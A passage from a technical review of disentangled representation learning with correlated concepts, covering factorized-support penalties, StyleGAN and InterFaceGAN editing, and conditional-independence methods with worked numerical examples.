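$$z_1 = c_1, \qquad z_2 = \frac{c_2 - 0.8\,c_1}{0.6}.$$

The second factor measures how long the feet are for a person of that height. Both factors have variance 1 and their covariance is $(0.8 - 0.8)/0.6 = 0$, so they are independent standard normals. To edit, we need the inverse:

$$c_1 = z_1, \qquad c_2 = 0.8\,z_1 + 0.6\,z_2.$$

Raising $z_1$ by 1 makes the person one standard deviation taller, but it also lengthens the feet by 0.8 standard deviations.

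No rotation repairs this. Any linear code with independent standard normal factors gives $c_1 = a_{11} z_1 + a_{12} z_2$ and $c_2 = a_{21} z_1 + a_{22} z_2$, and the correlation between the concepts requires

$$a_{11}a_{21} + a_{12}a_{22} = 0.8.$$

If each factor changed only one concept, both products would be zero. So at least one factor must change both concepts. For example, a code can use the sum and the difference of the two concepts, each rescaled to variance 1. Raising the sum factor by 1 raises height and foot length by 0.95 each, so this factor represents overall size.

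A user who knows the mixing can still edit height alone by changing two factors together. In the code above, raising $z_1$ by 1 and lowering $z_2$ by 1.33 leaves the feet unchanged. The concepts are still separable, but editing one alone now requires changing more than one coordinate.

Correlation also makes some definitions of disentanglement impossible to meet. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, point out that if one factor encodes the shape of a banana, the colour is probably yellow. Even a perfect shape factor therefore carries information about colour, which those definitions forbid. They instead require that each factor give no further information about other concepts once its own concept is known, and that it contain all the information in the input about its own concept. The faithful code for height and foot length passes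 both tests. The independent code fails the first because foot length and $z_2$ together determine height exactly, and it fails the second because $z_2$ alone explains only 36 per cent of the variance in foot length.

### Why the best likelihood requires entangled factors

Suppose a generative model has faithful factors but draws them independently. It then chooses heights and foot lengths separately. About one person in 40 will be more than one standard deviation above average in height and more than one below in foot length, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 in the data. Träuble and colleagues turn this observation into a general result, under these assumptions:

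- The model draws its factors from a fixed factorized density, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$.
- The density of the true concepts, $p^*(c)$, is not factorized.
- Some smooth, reversible map with a smooth inverse turns $p^*(c)$ into $p(z)$.

In the proof, the model also converts factors into concepts and then produces images from those concepts exactly as the real process does. Under these conditions, Träuble and colleagues prove that the model can match the true distribution of images only if its factors are entangled. Some entangled representation always achieves this match, but not every one does.

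The proof also requires the concepts to be visible in the images. If every photograph stopped at the ankles, a model could get the foot lengths wrong without increasing its loss. When the concepts are visible, the smallest possible loss for a disentangled model equals their total correlation, here 0.51 nats per image. Penalizing total correlation makes this worse. In a β-TCVAE with $\beta = 6$, precise faithful factors would incur a penalty of 3.1 nats per image, while the independent code would incur none.

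This result goes further than the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, in which a disentangled model fits the data as well as its entangled equivalents. When concepts are correlated, the disentangled model fits worse. Real methods have other biases, so Träuble and colleagues ran experiments to see whether these outweigh the worse fit.

### Training on correlated data

They trained 4,260 models in total. For the 2,880 unsupervised ones they used the six methods of the earlier study by Locatello and colleagues, with six penalty strengths and five random seeds each. In each of five dataset variants, they made one pair of concepts correlated. With both concepts scaled to run from 0 to 1, they sampled images with probability

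$$p(c_1, c_2) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(c_1 - c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A smaller $\sigma$ gives a stronger correlation. The experiments used $\sigma$ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 for concepts with many evenly spaced values. All the other concepts varied independently.

To measure entanglement, they computed the importance of each of the ten coordinates for each concept, as for the DCI score. They linked a coordinate to a concept if its importance for that concept exceeded a threshold, and scored each pair of concepts by the highest threshold at which the two were still connected. For example, if one coordinate has importance 0.6 for size and 0.4 for angle, and no other coordinate links them, the pair scores 0.4. A higher score means the concepts share coordinates more heavily.

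| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs at σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Shapes3D: object colour and size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
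| Shapes3D: object colour and viewing angle | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.10 |

Each score for a correlated pair is an average over 180 models. On Shapes3D, a dataset of simple three-dimensional scenes, entanglement is clear at $\sigma = 0.4$ and slight at 0.7. Träuble and colleagues conclude that the methods can still disentangle weakly correlated concepts but not strongly correlated ones. The evidence comes mainly from Shapes3D, because on the other two datasets the scores change in the same direction but by only 0.04 to 0.06 between no correlation and the strongest correlation.

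The inspected Shapes3D models, trained with size and angle strongly correlated, typically had two coordinates that each mixed the two concepts. One coordinate followed the line along which size and angle increase together, and the other ran across it, like the sum and difference factors for height and foot length. We would also expect this from the tendency of VAEs towards principal directions, described earlier.

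One of these mixed models had the best DCI score of all 180 in its group. It had separated the other concepts well, and an average over all concepts can hide one entangled pair. It could also reconstruct images with combinations of size and angle that had practically zero probability in training. The codes of these images extended the grid formed by the training images, which lay at an angle to the coordinates. So the model had learned to represent the two concepts separately but not given each its own coordinate.

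### Repairing the factors with labels or pairs

This explains why a few labels can help so much. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the two concepts from the two mixed coordinates of each trained model, then replaced the coordinates with the predictions. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score on Shapes3D fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at $\sigma = 0.2$, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at $\sigma = 0.4$. The median for other pairs was 0.08 in both cases.

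The repair was nearly complete for the moderate correlation but not for the strong one, where even 10,000 labels reduced the score only to 0.15. A linear regression also fails when the mixing involves more than two coordinates, or when a concept such as colour has no natural order. A nonlinear network sometimes does better in these cases. Where the repair works, its outputs are no longer independent, because accurate predictions of correlated concepts are correlated too.

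They also trained models on pairs of images that differ in a single concept, without telling the model which one. The method compares the codes of the two images, estimates which coordinates have changed, and averages the rest so that both images share them. If the differing concept belonged to the correlated pair, they sampled its new value from its conditional density given the other concept, so these image pairs preserved the correlation too.

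Models trained on pairs of examples that differ in only a few respects often reached a perfect DCI score, however strong the correlation. A pair can show the same height with slightly different foot lengths, and a single factor for overall size cannot represent that change. The loss still included a factorized prior, which favours factors that mix correlated concepts, but the effect of the pairs evidently outweighed it. Such pairs may be available for a robot arm, because successive video frames often differ in one respect, but we cannot photograph a person twice with only their sex changed.

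### Sampling from one space and editing in another

The mathematical conflict disappears if the factors need not follow a fixed density. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) removed this requirement in StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces described in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. A traditional generator turns a random normal vector directly into an image, so each combination of concepts has to occupy a region whose probability matches its frequency in the data. If the data contain no long-haired men, no region may produce them. The space must be warped to close the gap, and moving along a straight line through it then changes several concepts at once. Karras and colleagues note that the problem does not show up in the artificial datasets common in this field, because they contain every combination equally often.

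StyleGAN still starts from a normal vector $z$, but a mapping network of eight layers first turns it into another vector, $w$, which then controls every layer of the generator. Nothing prescribes the density of $w$. For height and foot length, the mapping could be

$$w_1 = z_1, \qquad w_2 = 0.8\,z_1 + 0.6\,z_2,$$

so that $w$ equals the concepts. Drawing $z$ gives realistic people, and changing $w_1$ changes height alone. Training does not require this particular mapping. Karras and colleagues suppose that it tends towards something similar because realistic images should be easier to generate from separated concepts.

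The StyleGAN paper measured how well a flat boundary in a generator's input or intermediate space separates faces with an attribute from faces without it, over 40 attributes. The score is 1 for perfect separation and rises with errors. It was 10.78 in the input space of a traditional generator and 3.79 in StyleGAN's intermediate space. Adding a mapping network to the traditional generator gave an intermediate space that scored 6.52, but raised the input space's score to 170.29. These 2018 figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they support the argument that a network will distort its input space if it can represent the concepts in another space. They do not show whether moving across one boundary leaves the other attributes unchanged.

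### Projecting one attribute out of another

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, tested such edits with InterFaceGAN, which does not retrain the generator. They generated 500,000 faces and used a classifier to score them for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they fitted a flat boundary between the clearest positive and negative examples. The unit vector $n$ perpendicular to that boundary is the editing direction, and the edit is $z + \alpha n$.

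In PGGAN, a traditional generator with a normally distributed input, making a face older tended to make it male too. The directions for age and gender had a cosine of 0.49, and the two attributes had a correlation of 0.42 in the generated faces. For gender and eyeglasses, the cosine was 0.52 and the correlation 0.47. The values are close because, when the input is standard normal and the scores are linear, the correlation between two scores equals the cosine between their directions. Correlated concepts therefore cannot have perpendicular directions in such a space.

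To change attribute 1 without attribute 2, Shen and colleagues subtract the overlap and move along

$$n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2.$$

In the independent code for height and foot length, the two directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the formula gives $(0.36, -0.48)$. This is the correction found earlier, 1 up and 1.33 down, on a smaller scale. A step of length 1 in this direction raises height by only 0.6, so making someone two standard deviations taller with the same feet takes a step of 3.3 instead of 2. Longer steps are riskier, because faces more than about 5 units from a boundary no longer looked like the same person.

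Projection protects only the attributes that the user lists. In one example, changing gender while preserving age and glasses left the hair blended into the background. Projection also did not work in StyleGAN's intermediate space. Moving along the age direction there also changed glasses, but the two attributes' directions were nearly perpendicular, so subtracting the overlap changed almost nothing. Cosines between directions match correlations between attributes when the space is normally distributed, but not necessarily when it has another density.

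The longer study *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) measured these side effects by scoring 2,000 faces before and after each edit. In PGGAN, the age edit raised the age score by 0.50 and the male score by 0.35. In StyleGAN's intermediate space, it raised the age score by 0.54, the male score by 0.03 and the glasses score by 0.20, so this space did not separate every pair of attributes. The two generators learned from different photographs, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference between their results.

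### What independence costs in alignment

Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, calculate how closely factors can match known concepts under various constraints. They assume that multiplying a representation by any invertible matrix loses no information, and look for the matrix that maximises the sum of the correlations between each factor and its own concept. All factors have variance 1. The factors are either allowed to correlate or required to be uncorrelated, and a parameter $\lambda$ gives compromises between these two cases. Another constraint, which they call exclusive, requires each factor to be uncorrelated with every concept except its own.

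Each version has a closed-form solution. The first three columns of numbers below come from applying these solutions to height and foot length, with a representation that captures both fully. The last column comes from inverting each code.

| Constraint on the factors | Correlation with own concept | Correlation with other concept | Correlation between factors | Change in foot length when an edit raises height by 1 |
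|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Compromise, λ = ½ | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Uncorrelated factors | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Exclusive | 0.60 | 0 | −0.80 | 0.80 |

Łazęcka and Szczurek prove that the correlations with own concepts always rank in this order, although they can tie. At a correlation of 0.8, independence reduces alignment only slightly, from 1 to 0.89. It affects editing more, because making someone taller now lengthens the feet half as much.

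The exclusive factors show that lack of correlation with other concepts is a poor guide to editing. The exclusive height factor is $(c_1 - 0.8\,c_2)/0.6$, the part of height that foot length does not predict. Foot length has a corresponding factor, and holding that factor fixed while height rises by 1 lengthens the feet by 0.8. In a normal space, Shen and colleagues' projected direction is the same as the exclusive factor's direction. They move along it, which preserves the other attribute, whereas Łazęcka and Szczurek use it to compute a factor's value.

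The experiments reproduced the predicted order on simulated data and on image representations from three pretrained models, CLIP, DINOv2 and ViT. The image test used 20 animal classes as concepts, and such labels are almost uncorrelated with one another, so it is weak evidence about strong correlation. Data from 150 breast-cancer patients with three tumour subtypes showed the same trade-off between alignment and independence. In the simulations, uncorrelated factors had lower DCI disentanglement and completeness, especially when the concepts were strongly correlated. But they did better on another common score, which measures how much better the best single factor predicts a concept than the second-best does, so the choice of score can decide which method appears better. The method needs a label for every concept, considers only linear maps, and was not tested on edits.

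*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) leaves out the independence penalty and instead trains a model so that mixtures of factors from different images form valid images. Its DCI score on Shapes3D was 0.84 without correlation and about 0.80 when one, two or three pairs of concepts were correlated with $\sigma = 0.1$. If $\sigma$ has the same meaning as before, that is a correlation of about 0.9. The small drop is encouraging, but the experiment used three seeds, and the scores varied by up to 0.1 between them. The experiment also did not include a penalised method on the same data for comparison, and an average score could again hide an entangled pair.

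*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) observes that normalizing flows, the family of invertible networks that includes Esser and colleagues' translator, have the same total-correlation penalty as VAEs but generally do not disentangle. It concludes that statistical independence does not define a factor. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) also argues that enforcing independence suppresses the causal relations between concepts. In the height example, the 0.8 moves from the density of the factors to a coefficient in the decoder, so the factors alone would show no relation between height and foot length.

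### Reasons to keep the correlation

Mixed factors have advantages. As Träuble and colleagues acknowledge, a model that encodes the correlations in its training data can match that data and generate similar examples. With the independent code for height and foot length, drawing each factor separately from a normal distribution produces people with realistic proportions. The code also compresses well, since the overall-size factor alone preserves 90 per cent of the total variance of the two concepts. Someone who asks for a taller person in a picture may also want the feet to grow.

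In the longer InterFaceGAN study, the correlations between attributes in PGGAN's generated faces were very close to those in its training photographs. This match is desirable if the aim is to imitate the training data, even though the same correlations caused unwanted changes when Shen and colleagues edited single attributes.

Träuble and colleagues nevertheless give three reasons to separate correlated concepts. First, the correlation may not be the same where the model is used, for example if the training data covered only one age group. Second, users may want to change one concept alone. Third, if one concept is a protected attribute such as sex, a factor that encodes both concepts can let that attribute influence predictions about the other. In their experiments, a measure of this unfairness rose as the correlation grew stronger.

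A model can have both advantages if it keeps faithful factors and learns their joint density. To generate a person, it would draw a height $c_1$ and then a foot length from a normal density with mean $0.8\,c_1$ and variance 0.36. It would lose none of the 0.51 nats, and editing height would not change foot length. The theorem of Träuble and colleagues does not rule this out, because it assumes a fixed factorized density. But when the density is learned, mixed factors can match the data as well as faithful ones. The likelihood then cannot determine which factors the model learns, so labels, pairs or assumptions about the decoder are needed.

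## Requiring only that every combination of concepts be possible

When the likelihood cannot tell faithful factors from mixed ones, a further condition may help. Independence would exclude the right answer if the concepts are correlated, but a factorized support, the condition that swaps between examples require, need not. With $S$ for the support of the joint density and $S_k$ for the set of values that factor $k$ takes on its own, the condition is

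$$S = S_1 \times S_2 \times \dots \times S_K.$$

Independent factors always meet this requirement, because a product of positive marginal densities is positive. Factors can also meet it without being independent. In the beard table, for example, bearded women are much rarer than they would be under independence, but no cell is empty.

### What the shape of the support reveals

Suppose two concepts, $a$ and $b$, each range from −1 to 1, and every combination has positive density. However strongly the concepts are correlated, the faithful code fills a square, which is the product of its two ranges.

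Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, as before, gives $u = (a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (b-a)/\sqrt2$, and the square becomes a diamond, $|u| + |v| \le \sqrt2$. Each coordinate takes every value from $-\sqrt2$ to $\sqrt2$, so the product of the ranges is a larger square whose corners lie outside the diamond. The corner $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$ is at distance 1 from the nearest point of the diamond, $(\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt2}{2})$. For the faithful code, the corresponding distance is 0. The support is therefore enough to distinguish the two codes, regardless of how often each combination occurs.

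The same test rejects every other linear mixture. An invertible linear map turns the square into a parallelogram whose sides are parallel to the axes only if each new coordinate depends on a single concept. For linear mixtures, a bounded factorized support therefore determines the concepts up to order, scale and sign, however correlated they are.

Roth and colleagues assume that the support is bounded, which is essential. The density of height and foot length in the earlier example was normal, so it is positive everywhere and remains so after any invertible linear mixing. The faithful code, the independent code and all the others therefore have distance 0.

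Nonlinear maps cause a different problem, because they can mix the coordinates of a bounded representation and still leave its support factorized. Wang and Jordan claimed in the September 2021 version of *Desiderata for Representation Learning* that a factorized support determines such a representation up to reordering and relabelling its coordinates, but Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*. Their map leaves points of a square unchanged if they are further than 0.9 from its centre, and rotates a point at a smaller distance $r$ by the angle $3.6\,(r - 0.9)$ in radians. The map is continuous and reversible, and it sends the square to itself. At $r = 0.45$ the rotation is 93 degrees, so the two coordinates have almost exchanged roles there, while near the edge they still represent their original concepts.

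The revised version, from February 2022, adds an assumption about how two competing representations are related. Ghosh and colleagues object that such assumptions normally concern the data-generating process, and that it is unclear what the new one implies about that process or how to test it. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* instead restricts the decoder, the map from factors to data, through a condition it calls functional orthogonality. If the support is also a box, possibly after stretching each coordinate separately, the concepts are identifiable up to the box's symmetries even when they are dependent. For a square, these symmetries only swap or reverse the coordinates. So a factorized support can replace independence in such a theorem, but the assumption about the decoder is still needed.

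### Turning the condition into a penalty

To train for this condition, Roth and colleagues need a number that says how far a support is from being factorized. They use the Hausdorff distance, which finds the point of one set that lies farthest from the other set. Every real code belongs to the product of the ranges, so only the distance from the product to the real codes matters. With $S^\times$ for that product, it is

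$$d_H(S, S^\times) = \max_{z \in S^\times} \; \min_{z' \in S} \|z - z'\|.$$

(For infinite sets, the maximum and minimum become a supremum and an infimum.) Nobody can observe the whole support, so each training step estimates the distance from a batch:

1. Encode a batch of 64 images.
2. Pick two coordinates, and combine every value of one with every value of the other. This gives $64^2 = 4{,}096$ combinations.
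3. For each combination, find the distance to the nearest real code.
4. Keep the largest of these distances, repeat for other pairs of coordinates, and add the results.

For example, a batch of three images with codes $(-1,-1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ gives nine combinations. The combination $(-1,1)$ has $(0,0)$ as its nearest real code, so the penalty is $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. If a fourth image had the code $(-1,1)$, the penalty would still be 1.41, because no image would have the code $(1,-1)$.

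The restriction to pairs also makes the calculation feasible. With ten coordinates, a batch of 64 has about $10^{18}$ full combinations. When Roth and colleagues drew 800,000 of these at random, the DCI disentanglement score on data without correlations was 0.67, compared with 0.77 for pairs. They attribute the difference to the training signal, since the maximum over full combinations selects a single distance, while the pairwise version selects one for every pair. They use 25 of the 45 pairs in each step. An epoch takes 60 seconds, compared with 52 for β-VAE and 96 for FactorVAE, which also trains a classifier.

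The penalty applies to the encoder's output before noise is added. This avoids the problem, described earlier, that penalizing the noisy codes can leave their means dependent.

On its own, the penalty has a useless solution. If the encoder maps every image to the same point, the only combination is itself a real code, so the distance is 0. Roth and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction loss, which rules out this solution because the decoder cannot rebuild different images from the same code. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) likewise calls this term "crucial to avoid collapse".

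The reconstruction loss keeps the codes from collapsing to a single point, but it doesn't fix their scale. Halving every code halves the penalty, and a flexible decoder can undo the halving. The encoder could therefore lower the penalty without separating anything, unless the noise has a minimum size or another term fixes the scale. Roth and colleagues tried requiring a minimum variance and a minimum range for each coordinate. Neither gave a consistent improvement, so shrinking does not seem to have been a serious problem in their experiments.

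### The same condition from causal assumptions

Wang and Jordan arrived at factorized support from their causal definition of disentanglement, in which the features that different dimensions capture do not affect each other. They call the condition independent support. Such features may still be correlated because of a common cause, such as the season in the example of a car's heater and headlights. If $s$ is the season, $a$ the heater setting and $b$ the headlight setting, then

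$$p(a, b) = \sum_s p(s)\,p(a \mid s)\,p(b \mid s).$$

Suppose some drivers use the heater in summer and some leave it off in winter, and the same is true of headlights. Every factor in the sum is then positive, so every combination of settings occurs. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* calls this kind of assumption positivity. The assumption fails if the heater and lights are always on in winter and always off in summer. Only two of the four combinations then occur, even though neither switch affects the other.

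An incomplete support shows that one feature affects another or that positivity fails, but a complete support doesn't rule out an effect. For example, cold air could make a driver more likely to turn on the lights without making it certain.

Wang and Jordan turn the condition into the independence-of-support score and a penalty based on it. Roth and colleagues found the condition on their own, by weakening the assumption of independent factors, and learned of Wang and Jordan's earlier preprint afterwards. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* treats the two versions of the condition as equivalent and chooses between the two groups' penalties based on how much tuning each would need.

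### Results with correlated concepts

Roth and colleagues trained over 20,000 models on three standard image collections, with up to 14 patterns of correlation. They used the formula of Träuble and colleagues, in which a smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation and $\sigma = 0.1$ gives about 0.9. They measured DCI disentanglement on test images without the correlations. These are the median scores for Shapes3D:

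| Correlation in training | β-VAE | β-TCVAE | Support penalty alone | β-VAE with support penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| One pair, σ = 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Two pairs, σ = 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Three pairs, σ = 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| One concept with all others, σ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

The paper claims relative gains in disentanglement of up to 61 per cent. Adding the support penalty to β-VAE raises the score by 67 per cent in the bottom row, but by 13 to 29 per cent in the other rows.

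Using the support penalty alone tests more cleanly whether factorized support can replace independence, and the results are mixed. The support penalty alone beats β-VAE in every row, though by less than 0.01 with two correlated pairs. β-TCVAE, which penalises total correlation, scores higher than the support penalty alone in two of the five rows and about the same in two more. Models with both the support penalty and the pressure towards independence score best. These experiments show that requiring complete support helps, but they are weaker evidence that dropping the independence requirement helps.

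The method does less well on the other two collections. On MPI3D, which contains images of a robot arm, tuning switched off the other penalties and the support penalty alone gave the best scores, but these ranged only from 0.33 without correlation to 0.14 with three correlated pairs. On dSprites, adding the support penalty to β-TCVAE raised the score with two correlated pairs from 0.11 to 0.28, a relative gain of more than 140 per cent, but the concepts are still badly entangled.

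Roth and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the concepts from the codes when the correlations changed between training and testing. The support penalty improved β-VAE's accuracy by up to 28 per cent. The gains were small when the correlations changed little and grew with the size of the change. When the concepts were uncorrelated, the relative improvement in accuracy rose from 4 to 45 per cent as the number of labelled examples fell.

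They chose the best penalty strength for each setting, which requires labelled concepts. A user without labels may be able to use the Hausdorff estimate instead, since models with a lower distance on the training images tended to have higher disentanglement scores. This relation weakened when the concepts were strongly correlated, but it is still a better guide than Locatello and colleagues found when they looked for a way to pick good runs without labels.

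### Combinations that the data lack

When the concepts are most strongly correlated in these experiments, a batch gives a poor estimate of whether the condition holds. In the earlier example of concepts on the square from −1 to 1, every combination is possible in principle when $\sigma = 0.1$. But in a typical batch of 64 images the two values never differ by more than about 0.5, so the batch fills only a narrow band along the diagonal.

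For the faithful code, the empty corner $(-1, 1)$ is then 1.06 away from the band, ignoring the gaps between neighbouring images. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the band lies along one axis and is nearly an upright rectangle, so its farthest missing corner is only 0.25 away. The penalty is now lower for the rotated code, although the faithful one has the complete support. In this example, this reversal happens whenever the batch lacks combinations that differ by more than about 1.17.

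The same happens with normal data. A batch of heights and foot lengths forms an elongated cloud, and its empty corners lie more than twice as far from the data as those of the round cloud that the independent code produces. In theory the penalty is the same for both codes, but in practice it is lower for the one that mixes the concepts. This may partly explain why the scores fall so far with two or three correlated pairs. The single correlated pair in the table, an object's shape and size, lowered the score very little, though the score is an average and can hide an entangled pair.

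Larger batches help only if the collection contains the missing combinations. Ten concepts with ten values each have 4,500 combinations of two values, which a collection of 100,000 images could plausibly cover, but ten billion full combinations. The pairwise condition is therefore a sensible compromise, though it is weaker than requiring every full combination. The three coins from earlier, where the third shows heads exactly when the other two differ, satisfy the pairwise condition because every pair of results occurs. But only four of the eight triples are possible, so three consecutive swaps can still produce an impossible example.

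If a combination is impossible, the penalty pushes the model away from the correct answer however much data there is. Suppose the amount of facial hair ranges from 0 to 1 for men but only from 0 to 0.2 for women, and the sex factor is 0 or 1. The faithful code has no women with hair at 1, and the nearest real code to that combination is 0.8 away. If the model instead records each person's rank among people of the same sex, both sexes fill the whole range and the distance is 0. This is the rank code discussed earlier, in which changing only the sex factor can add a beard. So the weaker condition can entangle concepts in the same way as independence, but it does this only when combinations are absent, whereas independence does it whenever they are unusually rare.

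### Recombining factors and checking the result

The Hausdorff penalty compares codes, not the images that the missing combinations would produce. The method in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* evaluates such images. It encodes two images, builds a new code by taking each factor from one image or the other at random, and decodes the mixture. Two losses train the encoder. The prior loss uses a separate, frozen diffusion model to make the decoded image more realistic. The consistency loss encodes the decoded image again and requires the result to be closer to the mixed code than to the codes of other images.

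Without the consistency loss, the model could draw any realistic picture and ignore the mixed code. Penalising the plain distance between the two codes didn't work, because the codes of all images moved closer together until the distance was small for every picture. Comparing with other images prevents this collapse, which resembles the one that reconstruction prevents in the method of Roth and colleagues.

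Both losses improve the DCI score. On Shapes3D, it was 0.18 with reconstruction alone, 0.22 when only the prior loss was added, 0.60 when only the consistency loss was added, and 0.89 with both. Mixing two images at a time is enough, because repeated mixing can produce any combination. Mixing 64 images gave no better results.

The mixing rule specifies which combinations should be valid. For attributes such as colour and size, each factor may replace only its counterpart, since a face with two noses is not valid. For separate objects in a scene, any object may replace any other. When the method used the object rule to learn attributes, its score fell from 0.89 to 0.13. Users therefore have to know in advance what kind of concepts their data contain. Even then, the paper gives no guarantee that the method will recover those concepts.

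The small drop in score under correlation, reported earlier, came from a much harder test than the paper suggests. The paper describes $\sigma = 0.1$ as a correlation of 0.1, but in the set-up it takes from Roth and colleagues, that value gives a correlation of about 0.9. With three correlated pairs, the method scored 0.80, and β-VAE with the support penalty scored 0.48. The comparison is rough because the newer method also uses a diffusion decoder and represents each factor as a vector, so the gap may not come entirely from the losses.

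The paper attributes the small drop to its requirement not penalising correlation. That would be true if the prior loss tested only whether an image is possible, but the loss is based on likelihood, which the diffusion model learns from the training collection. If concepts in that collection are correlated, faithful factors produce mixtures that are improbable under the model. For height and foot length, with a correlation of 0.8, random mixtures of faithful factors have an average negative log-likelihood 1.8 nats higher than mixtures of independent factors. The prior loss should therefore favour factors that mix concepts, much as a factorized prior does. The scores suggest that this effect is weak in practice, perhaps because the loss is computed on images with added noise, which blurs the difference between rare and common combinations.

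## Common causes and causal links between concepts

How an edit to one concept should affect another depends on why the two are correlated. Tall people tend to have long feet, and old people tend to have grey hair. Every combination is possible in both pairs, so neither correlation nor support distinguishes them. Age and sex affect both height and foot length, so making a person taller should not change their feet. But age itself turns hair grey, so making a person forty years older should usually change their hair too.

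### Independence given a common cause

Suppose age and sex explain the whole correlation of 0.8 between height and foot length. (In reality, genes and nutrition contribute too.) Among people of the same age and sex, the two concepts are then independent. With $s$ for age and sex together,

$$p(c_1, c_2 \mid s) = p(c_1 \mid s)\,p(c_2 \mid s).$$

If factors match the concepts one to one, their joint density, like that of the concepts, factorizes within each group but not in the population as a whole.

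A penalty on dependence between factors across the whole population therefore penalises the correct factors. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, prove that it also removes information. If factor $z_1$ were enough to recover height, $c_1$, and factor $z_2$ enough to recover foot length, $c_2$, the factors would share at least as much information as height and foot length do. So if $I(c_1; c_2) > 0$, forcing $I(z_1; z_2) = 0$ leaves at least one factor with incomplete information about its concept, even if every training example is labelled.

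One could instead require independence given $s$, but few datasets record every common cause. Funke and colleagues condition on the concepts themselves:

$$I(z_1; z_2 \mid c_1) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad I(z_1; z_2 \mid c_2) = 0.$$

Among people of the same height, a faithful height factor varies only because of measurement noise unrelated to their feet. It therefore meets both conditions, however strongly height and foot length are correlated. The independent code from earlier, whose factors are height and foot length relative to height, fails the second condition because each factor determines the other among people with the same foot length.

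Funke and colleagues assume a common cause, but the argument works equally well if one concept affects the other. The conditions can therefore separate correlated concepts without identifying the source of the correlation, so they can't determine whether editing one concept should change the other.

### What conditional independence achieved

Funke and colleagues first tested the idea on two normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, like height and foot length, each measured with some noise. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.01, but its results match 0.1. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the measurements, the best linear estimates of the first variable were:

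| Training goal | Estimate | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the labels | $0.81\,x_1 + 0.14\,x_2$ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Also make the factors independent | $1.07\,x_1 - 0.46\,x_2$ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Also make them conditionally independent | $x_1$ | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Labels alone do not separate height from foot length, because foot length helps to correct a noisy measurement of height. Using foot length improves the height estimate while the two are correlated and makes it worse once the correlation disappears. Compared with labels alone, enforcing conditional independence is one percentage point worse while the correlation lasts and three points better once it disappears. Enforcing unconditional independence is worse than both approaches in either situation.

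An adaptation of FactorVAE's shuffling method for images shuffles the factors only among examples with the same value of one concept. This version needs discrete labels, and the computation it requires grows with the number of concepts and values.

One test used CelebA faces, selected so that most men smiled and most women did not, with a correlation of 0.8. A classifier trained only on the labels failed to recognise unsmiling men 49 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the conditional method. The gains were larger at medium and high correlations, and the method did not worsen performance at low ones. These experiments measured only predictions and did not test edits. Funke and colleagues point out that the method requires knowing in advance which correlations a model should ignore.

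### Variation hidden within a label

Conditioning on a label works only if examples with the same label do not differ in ways that matter. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, give the example of recognising activities from motion sensors. The label "walking" covers both strolling and brisk walking, and some people rarely walk briskly, so pace is correlated with identity among the walking examples. If the activity factor has to be independent of identity within this label, it loses information about pace, which a classifier needs to tell brisk walking from running.

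Their method groups the examples with each label into clusters, called modes, and requires independence within each mode. Training alternates between improving the factors and improving the clusters. A bad cluster can still make the encoder lose information. Suppose a cluster contains equal numbers of examples from two true modes, and one person accounts for a quarter of the first and three quarters of the second. That person's examples from the two modes make up 12.5 and 37.5 per cent of the cluster, but 25 per cent each after shuffling. The method learns weights for the shuffled examples, ideally 0.5 and 1.5 here, so that the encoder can keep the difference between the modes.

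Hu and Chen measured how accurately a classifier predicted one concept when its correlation with another concept had changed since training. For the first three datasets below, they reversed the correlation, and for the last two they tested on new people or operating conditions. Roth and colleagues proposed the support penalty.

| Dataset and predicted concept | Labels only | Independence within each label | Support penalty | Independence within each mode |
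|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits: odd or even | 79.2% | 58.5% | 66.5% | 85.2% |
| Coloured clothing: sporty or chic | 77.8% | 61.8% | 66.2% | 84.1% |
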